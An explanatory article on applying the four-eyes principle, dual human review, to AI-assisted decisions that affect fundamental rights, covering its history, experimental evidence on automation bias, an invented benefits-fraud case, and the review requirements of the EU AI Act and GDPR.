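# The four-eyes principle as a safeguard for AI decisions affecting fundamental rights

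## What is the four-eyes principle, and what does it mean for a decision made with AI?

The four-eyes principle is the rule that a decision takes effect only after two people have checked it. Banks, hospitals and armed forces use versions of it under names such as dual control and the two-person rule. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, a reference entry for risk managers, adds that the second person must be independent and competent to judge the work.

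With AI, the four-eyes principle (or "dual review") means that two people review a system's output before it affects the person it concerns. The output might be a proposed face match, a risk score, a fraud flag, or a recommendation to turn someone down, and each reviewer can accept or reject it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers this a sign of good oversight. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the EDPS asks whether more than one person independently oversees decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as disciplinary proceedings or the withdrawal of funds. The checklist is a self-assessment tool and creates no legal duty.

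### From bank vaults to nuclear weapons

The documented history of the four-eyes principle as a security measure starts with protecting money, although films have tied it to two officers turning launch keys. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes an early case from 1855, when gold was shipped from London to Paris. The gold travelled in safes with two locks, and the railway company kept the keys in different towns so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves still opened the safes, because people inside the company helped them take wax impressions of both keys. An employee had kept one of the keys in an unlocked cupboard.

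In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised safe-deposit companies to open and close their vaults only with two people present, and never to keep a key to a rented box. The committee was mainly worried about liability, because a company whose staff could not open a box alone could defend itself when a customer claimed that something was missing. Accountants call the same idea segregation of duties, where the person who makes a deal does not also settle the payment. According to *Four eyes*, a page on the Association of Corporate Treasurers' ACT Wiki, no employee should be able to both commit and conceal a fraud or an error.

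The earliest nuclear document Pedersen found is a 1962 memorandum from President Kennedy on locking devices for American weapons in NATO hands. In an attachment, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed what the locks had to guard against, beginning with "an individual psychotic". Later Air Force rules required both people involved to know the task well enough to spot an incorrect or unlawful act quickly, rather than just stand by and watch.

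### Dishonesty and honest mistakes

The four-eyes principle has historically been used to stop a single insider from abusing a position and to catch honest mistakes. Pedersen reports that the insider was the only threat common to all eight industries he reviewed.

These purposes require different things of the second person. A second key-holder can stop a thief by withholding his key, even if he knows nothing about gold. To catch an error, the second person needs time, knowledge and some willingness to doubt a colleague.

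A second review of an AI decision mainly serves to catch mistakes by the system and the first reviewer. An official who wrongly confirms a fraud flag usually gains nothing by it and has simply trusted the system's score. But abuse is still possible. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that a reviewer and a system can arrive at the same unfair result, such as overpriced loans that benefit the lender. A second employee of the same lender probably has the same incentive to favour it.

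The evidence that the principle prevents even dishonesty is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, Schikora (2011) had 192 participants in Munich play a bribery game. A "firm" could offer money to an "official", who could take it and return a favour at the public's expense. With one official, corrupt deals succeeded 25 percent of the time. With two officials, either of whom could veto the deal, they succeeded 47 percent of the time when each received the full bribe and 42 percent when the two split it. If the two had decided independently, each accepting a quarter of the time, only about 6 percent of deals would have succeeded. But officials who disagreed learned of each other's choices and could then exchange messages. Schikora attributes the result to pairs being better at working out that steady cooperation with the briber was profitable.

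Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, applied the four-eyes principle to the briber's side instead. They found no effect in a single round and fewer bribes when the game was repeated. These were laboratory games for small sums, so they are not a sound basis for a national anti-corruption policy. The lesson that carries over to AI is that giving each person a veto does not make their judgements independent.

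### One benefit claim, two officials

In an invented example, Petra Lang receives housing support from a benefits office. The office is the "deployer", the EU AI Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. Its software compares what claimants declare with payroll records. In March, a former employer paid Lang a lump sum for several months of holiday pay it owed her. The software treats the sum as a new monthly salary and flags her for fraud, with a score of 87 out of 100.

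Hughes, a caseworker, opens the file. At the top are the flag, the score and the words "undeclared employment income", with the documents below. The payslip is marked "arrears", so Hughes will probably see the mistake if he reads it, but not if he reads only the score and the sum. He confirms the flag. The file then goes to Amin, who checks the same documents, and the office stops payment only if she confirms too. If she rejects the flag, Lang's payments continue and the office has to settle the disagreement. Under the EDPS checklist, the office should have a documented tie-breaker for this, with escalation to senior management where necessary.

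Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, is a real and much larger counterpart to this case. It compared tax records with the income welfare claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many passed them through without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume. A second official working to the same target would also have had a reason to hurry.

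Hughes and Amin did a **sequential review**, in which the second reviewer checks the case after the first has finished. In a **parallel review**, both work on the same case at the same time. The review is **blinded** if Amin cannot see Hughes's verdict, which is a separate choice from timing. The EDPS combines the two by defining parallel review as one in which neither person knows what the other has decided. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), a psychological study of double inspection, treats them separately, which is more useful for designing a procedure. For example, two nurses can calculate a drug dose one after the other with the earlier result hidden, while two pilots can watch one autopilot at the same time and talk about it throughout.

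Even if Amin can't see Hughes's verdict, both of them still see the score of 87. The office could hide the score as well until each official had written down a view of the payslips. The EDPS suggests something similar where time allows, with the operator recording a decision before seeing the system's. This takes more work, and the office presumably bought the software to save work. It is also harder than it sounds, because if only flagged files reach Hughes, he knows what the software concluded as soon as a file arrives.

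The office also needs a rule for combining the two verdicts. Lang's office uses a **both-must-confirm rule**, which allows action only if both reviewers accept the output. Under an **either-may-flag rule**, one reviewer's suspicion is enough to flag a case. An airport might sensibly open a bag if either of two screeners finds it suspicious, because a needless search takes only a few minutes and a missed weapon could kill people. If Lang's office used that rule, a mistake by either reviewer could cut off her money.

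### How both officials can miss the same mistake

Under the both-must-confirm rule, Lang keeps her support if at least one official notices the arrears. Suppose each would notice them in 70 percent of such files. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the arrears in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of files, and at least one would notice in the other 91 percent. Cymek uses these figures for two inspectors looking for a faulty component, and adds that people who duplicate each other's work are rarely independent in practice. If Amin missed the arrears in exactly the files where Hughes did, the figure would stay at 70 percent, the same as if Hughes had checked alone.

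**Correlated errors** are errors that two reviewers make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. One cause is **automation bias**, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough. Hughes sees the 87 and stops reading, and Amin later does the same. **Social loafing**, putting less effort into a task because someone else shares it, can also contribute if each of them skims because the other is reviewing the case too. Experiments have found loafing in some double-checking arrangements but not in others.

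Two diligent people can also make the same mistake. If the payslip read only "payment", both might reasonably take it for wages. If the same training course had taught them that lump sums usually mean undeclared work, both would tend to suspect it in every such file. Telling them to try harder would do little to prevent these mistakes.

### Appeals, committees and the lone checker

Dual review happens before Lang loses anything and requires no action from her. An appeal comes after the decision, and to bring one she would have to notice the missing payment, find out why it stopped and argue her case while the rent fell due. The EDPS checklist lists the two as separate items, and an office that has one still needs the other, since two officials can both be wrong.

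A committee discusses a case and gives a joint verdict. Discussion may bring out a fact that one member overlooked. It may also let the most confident member settle the matter, and afterwards nobody can tell how many members would have reached the verdict alone. Schikora's pairs could chat and then decided jointly, so they worked more like a committee than like Hughes and Amin. This is one more reason to be cautious about applying his results to separate checks.

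The software does not count as one of the two reviewers under the four-eyes principle, because it produced the claim that needs checking. If one official reviews its output, that official is the only check on it. One official is enough to meet the EDPS definition of human oversight, which requires at least one human operator, but not enough for dual review. It can also be hard to tell from outside how much that official contributes. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Whether that figure is reassuring or alarming depends on how often the recommendations were right.

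### The rights at stake

The reason for paying two people to check one output is the harm a wrong output can do. In Lang's case, the right affected is social protection. Poland's employment offices affected the same right between 2014 and 2019, when they used a profiling algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it.

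In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that rated suspects as a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Suspects' liberty was at stake because the rating helped officers decide whether to charge them or release them to a rehabilitation programme. When a judge relies on a score, the right to a fair hearing is also at stake. Courts in the Basque Country use a score that estimates the likelihood of severe violence against a partner. The EDPS cites reports that judges often lacked the training to interpret it and sometimes followed it uncritically. Errors in either direction do harm in these cases, since a score that is too low can leave a victim exposed.

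Recommendations in hiring and lending raise the question of non-discrimination. In experiments with 1,400 professionals, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found no tendency for people to follow an AI system's fair recommendations over its unfair ones. (Some of the tools above are plain scoring formulas rather than AI in the current sense. The person who checks the score faces much the same problem either way.)

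Privacy is most clearly at issue in remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a database. For example, a camera system may flag a passer-by as a possible match for a face on a police watchlist, and officers stop and search her. Even if they let her go ten minutes later, they have already intruded on her privacy, so a check can protect her only if it happens before anyone approaches her. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires a second reviewer specifically for this use.

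## Where does the law require two reviewers, and where is one enough?

The EU AI Act requires two reviewers for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. Article 14(5) forbids a deployer to act on an identification until at least two people have separately checked and confirmed it. For every other high-risk system, the Act requires human oversight but sets no minimum number of people. The two-person rule applies from 2 December 2027, and EU or national laws can exempt police and border authorities from it. Countries outside the EU, and US states with their own facial recognition laws, may have different requirements.

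### Which systems need two reviewers

"High-risk" is the Act's label for systems that are legal but have to meet strict requirements, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Article 14(5) covers only point 1(a) of that list, remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) show how the definition of that term applies. The system must work from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. Software that follows a man across several cameras by matching his gait to a stored profile is therefore covered, but software that follows him by his red scarf is not.

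Point 1(a) excludes biometric verification, where the system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport chip is doing verification, so the Act doesn't require a second reviewer. If the gate also ran her face against a criminal database, that search would count as remote biometric identification. The Act excludes verification because it probably has only a minor impact on people's rights.

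The condition that people are identified without their active involvement is harder to defend. The European Commission gives the example of a fenced-off part of a city square during a major event, where a scanner compares everyone who enters with a watchlist of terrorism suspects. Notices announce the scanner, and visitors have to stand in a marked spot and face it. The draft guidelines treat this as active involvement, so the system is not remote and the two-person rule does not apply. They treat police comparison of a suspect's custody photograph with a database the same way. But a false match at the fence could get an innocent visitor detained just as easily as one from a camera on a wall. Posed photographs are probably sharper and should produce fewer false matches, but that doesn't help the people who are still wrongly matched.

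The European Commission published these guidelines as a draft in May 2026, and they are not binding. The companion volume, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), leaves authoritative interpretation of the Act to the Court of Justice of the EU.

### What the two people have to do

Suppose someone throws a flare during a football match. The club later compares stadium camera footage with a database of known offenders, and the system returns a possible match, a man called Novak. The club wants to ban him from the ground. The draft guidelines list this kind of search as remote biometric identification. Whether data protection law would allow a football club to keep such a database is a separate question.

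Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the club may take "no action or decision" on the basis of the match until two people have confirmed it. The club can't ban Novak before then. Because the rule also covers actions that aren't formal decisions, it can't send stewards to question him at the next game either.

The two people must each confirm that the man in the footage is Novak. They don't have to agree that he threw the flare or that a ban is a fair response. One manager could decide both alone. This is narrower than the dual review in Petra Lang's case, where Hughes and Amin both looked at whether the office had grounds to stop her payments.

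Article 14(5) requires the identification to be "separately verified and confirmed". Both people must confirm the match, so a single rejection is enough to stop the club from relying on it. The meaning of "separately" is less clear. It might mean only that each person checks the match themselves, or it might mean that neither knows the other's answer. The article does not require the club to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, or the system's match score from either of them. So if the second reviewer opened the file and saw "confirmed by Keller, score 94", the club would have a decent argument that it had complied. A court could take a stricter view, because a second check that just copies the first defeats the purpose of having two.

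The reviewers must be "natural persons", so a second face recognition program cannot replace one of them. They must also have the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority presumably includes the power to reject a match, since a review has no effect if the reviewer can only approve. The article does not specify what competence requires, such as a minimum score on a face-comparison test or a number of training hours.

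The company that makes the system, which the Act calls the provider, is partly responsible for the double check. It has to build in measures that ensure the check happens, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. For instance, the software could withhold Novak's name from the club's security office until two different user accounts had confirmed the match. That would stop one person from accidentally skipping the second check, but it couldn't show whether the second person had looked at the pictures.

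### What Recital 73 and the logs add

The Act's preamble justifies the special treatment of these systems by citing "the significant consequences for persons in the case of an incorrect match" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 73*). The same recital makes the rule easier to satisfy by allowing the two people to come from one organisation or several, and one of them to be the system's operator. The analyst who uploaded the stadium footage, chose the search settings and hopes for a result can therefore be the first reviewer, and a colleague at the next desk can be the second.

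According to the recital, the requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it "could be sufficient" for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically. Recitals help courts to interpret an article but cannot override it, and the article still requires two people to verify the match, so it would be a poor reading to treat two clicks as enough. More plausibly, the recital means that the log is sufficient proof of the checks and the club doesn't need signed forms as well.

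The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the corresponding duty to keep records. Systems under point 1(a) must be able to log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result. An inspector could learn from these logs that Keller and a colleague both handled Novak's match. But the logs need not show whether the colleague saw Keller's answer before giving their own, how long either of them looked, or how often second reviewers at the club disagree with first reviewers. A deployer that wants to know whether its second reviewers catch mistakes would have to log more than the Act requires.

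### The exemption for police and border authorities

The second half of Article 14(5) exempts systems used by police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person requirement if EU or national law considers a second check "disproportionate".

This exemption applies only where a law treats the two-person rule as disproportionate. A police chief can't make that judgement, so without such a law the rule binds the police like everyone else. Article 14(5) sets no test for what is disproportionate, doesn't limit the exemption to urgent cases and requires no substitute safeguard. It also leaves open whether the law must mention the two-person rule expressly, or whether a statute that lets one officer confirm a match is enough.

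There is a reasonable case for exempting some police uses from the two-reviewer rule. The Act lets police use live remote biometric identification in public places only in exceptional cases, such as searching for abducted people or preventing an imminent attack. In those cases, waiting for a second trained reviewer could do more harm than a false match. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary burglary, where detectives work from recorded footage and have days to compare the pictures. The Act's wording allows a legislature to exempt both.

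If every member state used the exemption in full, the two-reviewer rule would no longer cover police uses of the systems in point 1(a). Several of the European Commission's seven examples of such systems are plainly police work, such as identifying a burglar from a private security camera, or finding an offender by comparing child abuse images with a database of suspects. The clearest civilian example is a broadcaster that uses face and voice recognition to find public figures in its archive. If labelling a clip counts as an action under the rule, the broadcaster would need two people to confirm an identification, while a detective looking for a burglar might need only one.

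The football club would still need two people to confirm the match with Novak, who could be banned from the stadium, which is more serious than being mislabelled in an archive. But if the police ran the same footage against the same database, one reviewer could be enough, even though the police can arrest him. If the exemption were used in full, it would therefore remove the second reviewer from many of the cases where a wrong match does the most damage.

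Article 14(5) does not require member states to announce that they have used the exemption, so the only way to find out is to read each country's laws. Even then the answer can be unclear, as it is in Germany. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), a bill that the federal government sent to parliament in May 2026, would let the Federal Criminal Police Office compare biometric data, such as a wanted person's photograph, with publicly accessible material from the internet. The main clause on this, a new section 9a, allows comparison only for serious offences, and only if other methods would be hopeless or much harder. It rules out comparison with live data and normally requires police to get a court order before sending the data to a service outside the EU.

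Section 9a neither requires two people to confirm a match nor declares that requirement disproportionate. If it became law in that form, the natural conclusion would be that the AI Act's two-person rule applies to these searches from December 2027. The police could argue that parliament wrote a detailed list of safeguards without including a second reviewer, and so implicitly judged one unnecessary. That would be a weak argument for removing a protection, but the wording of the exemption does not clearly exclude it.

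When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) forbids them to base a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone solely on the system's output, even if they are exempt from the two-person rule. The European Commission treats this as an addition to the oversight rules in Article 14. To avoid relying on the output alone, an officer might check whether the person was somewhere else at the time.

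Article 26(10) also requires police to get authorisation when they use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convict. They must request it no later than 48 hours after starting, from a court or from an authority whose decisions a court can review. This brings in a second institution to decide whether the search is necessary, but nobody has to ask it whether the face in the footage is the suspect's. Police also need no authorisation for an initial identification, when they have a picture of an offender and want a name, even though a wrong match at that stage can turn an uninvolved person into a suspect.

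### How the wording changed, and when it applies

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 required at least two people to verify and confirm an identification, with no exemption. In its position of December 2022, the Council, which represents the national governments, made the check slightly stricter by adding the word "separately", but it also added the exemption, which lets governments waive the check for their own police. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 had no exemption, but it required the two people to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The final Act includes both the Council's and the Parliament's additions.

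The rule was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*, a law firm's briefing from shortly before the change, explained that the postponement depended on the Omnibus entering into force before the old deadline. The Omnibus entered into force only days before that deadline. It did not change the wording of Article 14(5).

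### One reviewer for everything else

The law would not require Petra Lang's benefits office to have Amin as a second reviewer. Software that helps decide who keeps a public benefit comes under a different point of Annex III, so only the general oversight rules in Article 14(1) to (4) apply. Under these rules, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article refers to "natural persons" in the plural but sets no minimum number, so one properly trained official would be enough.

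The general rules also require less of that official than Article 14(5) requires of each reviewer. The official must be able to step in, while both reviewers must check every identification before anyone acts on it. Read literally, paragraphs 1 to 4 would let Hughes supervise the fraud software by watching for odd patterns and opening a file only when something looked wrong. He would probably never see Lang's payslip.

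Article 14 does address automation bias, one reason why a reviewer might miss her case. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to name any cognitive bias. But the provider only has to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of the bias. They object that this duty falls on the provider, while the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where working conditions as well as software design can cause it. The deployer's own duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. A benefits office could buy well-designed software and appoint a capable official but give him only four minutes to review each file.

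They also doubt that the duty would be easy to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too heavily on a score, an inspector needs to know what the right answer was. In Lang's case, the inspector could establish that from the payslip. But if the score had predicted whether a suspect would reoffend, and the police had then detained him, nobody could find out whether he would have reoffended if left free.

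### When one reviewer counts as human intervention

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many of these decisions, and one reviewer can be enough to satisfy it too. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) follows the EU's data protection authorities in reading this as a general ban, which applies even if nobody objects.

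The ban does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. A human is therefore involved either before the decision or afterwards on request, but neither case requires a second person. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive has a similar provision for the police.

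Most of the difficulty with the ban on solely automated decisions is in deciding what "solely" means. The data protection authorities' joint guidelines require meaningful human involvement, because an office could otherwise avoid the ban by having an employee confirm every result without reviewing it. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider more than the automated result.

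Adding a second reviewer does not help an office pass this test. If Hughes and Amin both confirm Lang's fraud flag after reading only the score, the decision is arguably still solely automated. If Hughes reviews the case alone but reads the payslip and is free to reject the flag, the decision probably falls outside Article 22, even if he gets it wrong.

In its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tries to make the standard more practical by emphasising that reviewers should be able to take account of things the algorithm has missed. An algorithm might treat an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud when someone has just misplaced a comma, or flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. The authority warns that if reviewers have no room to consider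 such facts, the decision could still count as solely automated.

Reviewers can formally have that discretion and still not use it. In one of the draft's examples, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but begins to doubt herself because an algorithm has given the applicant a 9. She would struggle to justify her impression to her manager against such a precise number. In another, an intermediary working for insurers instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

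Once a human meaningfully reviews a decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and Levitina points out that an organisation may then decide it has no duty to tell people about the automated part. Lang might get a letter signed by Hughes and never learn that software had flagged her. She would have no reason to ask whether he had checked the flag, and if he hadn't, the office's breach of Article 22 would be very hard to detect.

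Enforcement has long been weak. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the predecessor of Article 22, in a 1995 directive, as rarely enforced and easily circumvented. There have been some penalties since. In 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations, including failing to provide the required safeguards for riders managed by its algorithms. Lazcoz and de Hert want organisations to use data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR already requires for risky processing, to show that their human reviewers make a difference. Levitina would also have the assessments cover the reviewers themselves, including their qualifications and performance.

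## Why do some expect dual review to become standard?

Some expect dual review to become standard mainly because the EDPS now lists it among the features of good oversight for any automated decision that seriously affects someone's rights. Some legal writers have made similar proposals, but none of them predicts that dual review will become standard. The expectation is an inference from these recommendations, from evidence that a single reviewer is a weak safeguard, and from the existing two-person rule for biometric identification.

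### Who recommends it, and how firmly

In its September 2025 paper on human oversight, the EDPS discusses the four-eyes principle as one of several techniques that organisations could combine, including audits, checking a sample of past decisions, and planting simulated errors to keep reviewers alert. Its concern here is that people who monitor a system that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention. The EDPS suggests that a second person helps to detect occasional mistakes, reduces the effect of one person's biases and strengthens accountability. It offers no legal interpretation and accepts that no single model of oversight suits every organisation.

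The EDPS's May 2026 checklist is more specific. Its four-eyes item applies to systems that only make recommendations as well as those that decide, so an institution can't skip it just because an official signs the final letter. The item covers decisions about as serious as those in Article 22 of the GDPR. If every organisation followed it, Petra Lang's case would need two reviewers.

But the checklist is only a self-assessment tool, and the EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, not for offices like Lang's benefits office. An institution that leaves the box unticked has found a gap in its own procedures but hasn't necessarily broken any rule.

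The evidence behind the recommendation is also thin. The 2025 paper cites only Schikora's bribery experiment for the benefits of a second person, and in that experiment corrupt deals succeeded more often when two officials had to agree. The experiment did not test whether a second official would notice an error such as a misread payslip.

In *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper comments on the checklist and considers it useful for companies too. On this item, however, the firm is more cautious than the EDPS. It writes that high-stakes decisions "may require" the four-eyes principle, escalation to senior management or a tie-breaker. It advises companies to test whether such decisions need another layer of review, which leaves them free to conclude that they don't.

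De Cooman (2024), in *Whose Bias Is It, Anyway?*, makes a more detailed case, focused on competition authorities. Cartel screening software looks for signs that companies are fixing prices or rigging bids, and a red flag can lead officials to raid a company's offices. De Cooman worries that officials will follow the software too readily, partly because they must write a well-reasoned decision to reject its recommendation, while the reasons for accepting it are easier to write.

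He uses "four-eyes principle" to mean any arrangement in which one person must approve both another person's decision and the written reasons for it. This is stricter than Article 14(5), which only requires two people to confirm a match. The second official would have to see why the first one agreed with the software.

De Cooman also wants the second official to come from an independent team. The French and Belgian authorities already separate investigators from decision-makers, so the decision-makers could check how the investigators used the software. The European Commission does both jobs in one department, so there he would assign the check to the hearing officer, an official who protects companies' procedural rights.

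He offers authorities a self-interested reason to accept this. If the Commission orders a raid without reasonable grounds for suspicion, the EU courts can annul the order, and the Commission then can't use the evidence it found. A second official who spots a weak justification beforehand could save the case. This incentive is probably strongest for authorities that face companies with good lawyers, because a benefits office has less reason to fear that Lang will take it to court.

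De Cooman argues by analogy that because separating investigators from deciders reduces tunnel vision, a separate check should also reduce over-reliance on software. He has no data on how often a second official would catch such over-reliance. That official might even be affected by one of the biases he describes, the tendency to continue someone else's course of action without considering new information.

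Laux, who co-wrote the paper on automation bias discussed above, starts from democratic theory. In a 2023 article he proposed "institutionalised distrust" for AI oversight, in which an institution earns trust by planning for error, bias and self-interest among its own staff. A benefits office that took this view would arrange the work so that any carelessness by Hughes did less damage, without assuming that he was careless.

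The EDPS summarises Laux's proposal as six principles, including collective decision-making. Involving several people or bodies can reduce individual biases and bad incentives, but it doesn't guarantee greater competence. The other principles include a written justification for using the system, limited terms for overseers, access to the courts and openness about whether the oversight is real. A deployer that only hired a second reviewer would be adopting a small part of Laux's proposal.

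### Does a single reviewer defer to the system?

The combined argument for wider use is roughly that a single reviewer often defers to the system, and some of the resulting harm can't be undone, so somebody has to catch the error before anyone acts on it. A second person can catch mistakes and biases particular to the first. EU law already requires two people for remote biometric identification, so legislators could write a similar rule for other decisions.

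There is good evidence that reviewers sometimes defer to AI systems. In an experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even if they were experienced. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose worse treatments when they saw a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation.

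The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had a different result. It began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes. They also received a small loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train software to predict who would work well or repay generously. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

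The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw grades from the fair software and 477 saw grades from the generic software. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned those using the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

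The professionals mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic one, though most would have earned more by following either.

But the software's small influence still affected women's chances. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those using the fair software showed no such tendency, and those using the generic software discriminated against women, despite the warning. The generic software also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

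Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre team behind the study, reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The experiment therefore suggests that single reviewers' own preferences can keep them from preventing discrimination even when they don't defer to AI, but it is poor evidence that they do defer. When the researchers asked about those preferences beforehand, Germans and Italians each tended to favour applicants of their own nationality.

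How far this applies to a real office is uncertain. The study took place online, although the EDPS calls it a field experiment, and the professionals earned about five euros each on average. They also chose between two strangers, which is a different task from approving or rejecting a fraud flag. An official who regularly works with one system, under a manager who expects quick results, may defer to it much more.

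The Eticas Foundation's audit of VioGén found that Spanish police agreed with the system 95 percent of the time. This is not necessarily stronger evidence of deference, because very different behaviour can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. An officer who studies every file and rejects exactly those 50 assessments agrees with the system 95 percent of the time. An officer who rejects 50 assessments at random has the same agreement rate, but on average would catch only two or three of the errors.

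To tell these officers apart, an auditor would need to know how often each one agreed with the system when it was wrong. This is hard to find out in domestic violence cases, because police protection may prevent the attack that the system predicted. It would be easier to have officers write down their own assessment before they see the system's, and then count how often they change it. That would at least show how much the system influences them, although some changes would be improvements.

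DLA Piper similarly notes that when a company's staff almost never override a system, the system may be excellent or the staff may rely on it too much. Frequent disagreement isn't reassuring either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals constantly disagreed with the software, and women still did worse when those professionals used the generic version.

The first step of the argument should therefore be that single reviewers are unreliable, sometimes because they trust the system too much and sometimes because they trust their own prejudices. These two causes require different strengths in a second reviewer. Someone who never sees the system's score may correct a colleague who deferred to it, but hiding the score won't help if both reviewers prefer the same kind of applicant.

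### Would a second reviewer fix the problem?

Some harm can't be undone, which is a good reason to check decisions before they take effect. The EDPS raises this problem with sampling, where reviewers examine a selection of decisions afterwards. By then a wrong decision may already have hurt someone, and people outside the sample get no review.

This doesn't show that the check needs two people. One official with half an hour might protect Lang better than two officials with four minutes each. Delay can also do permanent harm. If two officers had to agree before police protected a woman from a violent partner, he might attack her before the second officer reviewed her file. Irreversible harm is therefore a better argument for dual review of decisions that take something away from a person than of decisions that give them help. Both examples in the EDPS checklist, disciplinary proceedings and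 the withdrawal of funds, are of the first kind.

Whether a second reviewer would catch the first one's mistakes depends heavily on who the second reviewer is. Two German recruiters who prefer German applicants probably won't correct each other, while a German and an Italian might. Shared loyalty to an employer could also keep reviewers from correcting each other. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals after the experiment and found that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They were a small group of volunteers, but a colleague from the same department would plausibly do the same. The EDPS similarly warns that institutionalised distrust may not work where an organisation's unwritten norms are biased.

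De Cooman's independent team would address this better than a colleague who works alongside the first reviewer. It is also more expensive, and many deployers are too small to have a separate department to do the work.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the experiment that organisations should move from individual oversight to an integrated system. It proposes fairer software, staff training, a workplace culture that values fairness, clearer guidance on when to override the AI system, and continuous monitoring of outcomes. These measures do not include a second reviewer, although the call for an integrated system could sound like an endorsement of dual review.

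The biometric rule is a mixed precedent. It shows that EU legislators thought a two-person check was workable for at least one use of AI, but they chose to require it for only one of the high-risk uses they listed.

Apart from the question of cost, the rule may not transfer easily to predictions because they are harder to check. Two people can compare a face with a photograph, and there is a right answer to whether they show the same man, but they have no comparable way to confirm that a suspect has a "moderate" risk of reoffending. The precedent is therefore more useful for Lang's case than for scores that predict what someone will do.

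### The case against the prediction

No general law requires dual review. Only one narrower rule does, and governments can exempt their police from it. If dual review becomes standard, it will mostly be because deployers choose to pay for it.

Dual review takes considerable staff time, but the amount is easy to overstate. Suppose Lang's office receives 10,000 fraud flags a year and a proper review takes 30 minutes. The first review then takes 5,000 hours. If both reviewers must confirm a flag, the second needs to see only the flags that the first confirmed. If that is 60 percent of them, the second review adds 3,000 hours, or roughly the work of two full-time officials. The extra work may be justified to avoid wrongly cutting off people's housing support, but it would still be hard to win support for it in an office that bought the software to reduce its workload.

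In its 2025 paper, the EDPS acknowledges that in high-volume work such as welfare, it is often impractical for a human to review every automated decision even once, and that organisations may have to rely on samples. This is hard to reconcile with a checklist item that calls for more than one person on every decision with legal effects. An organisation could reconcile them by reserving dual review for decisions that go against someone, but the checklist doesn't suggest this.

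De Cooman concedes that his proposal would lengthen proceedings, but he thinks the extra time would be worthwhile if it prevented successful legal challenges. He also expects resistance, because officials have reputations to protect and tend to oppose any second look at their decisions.

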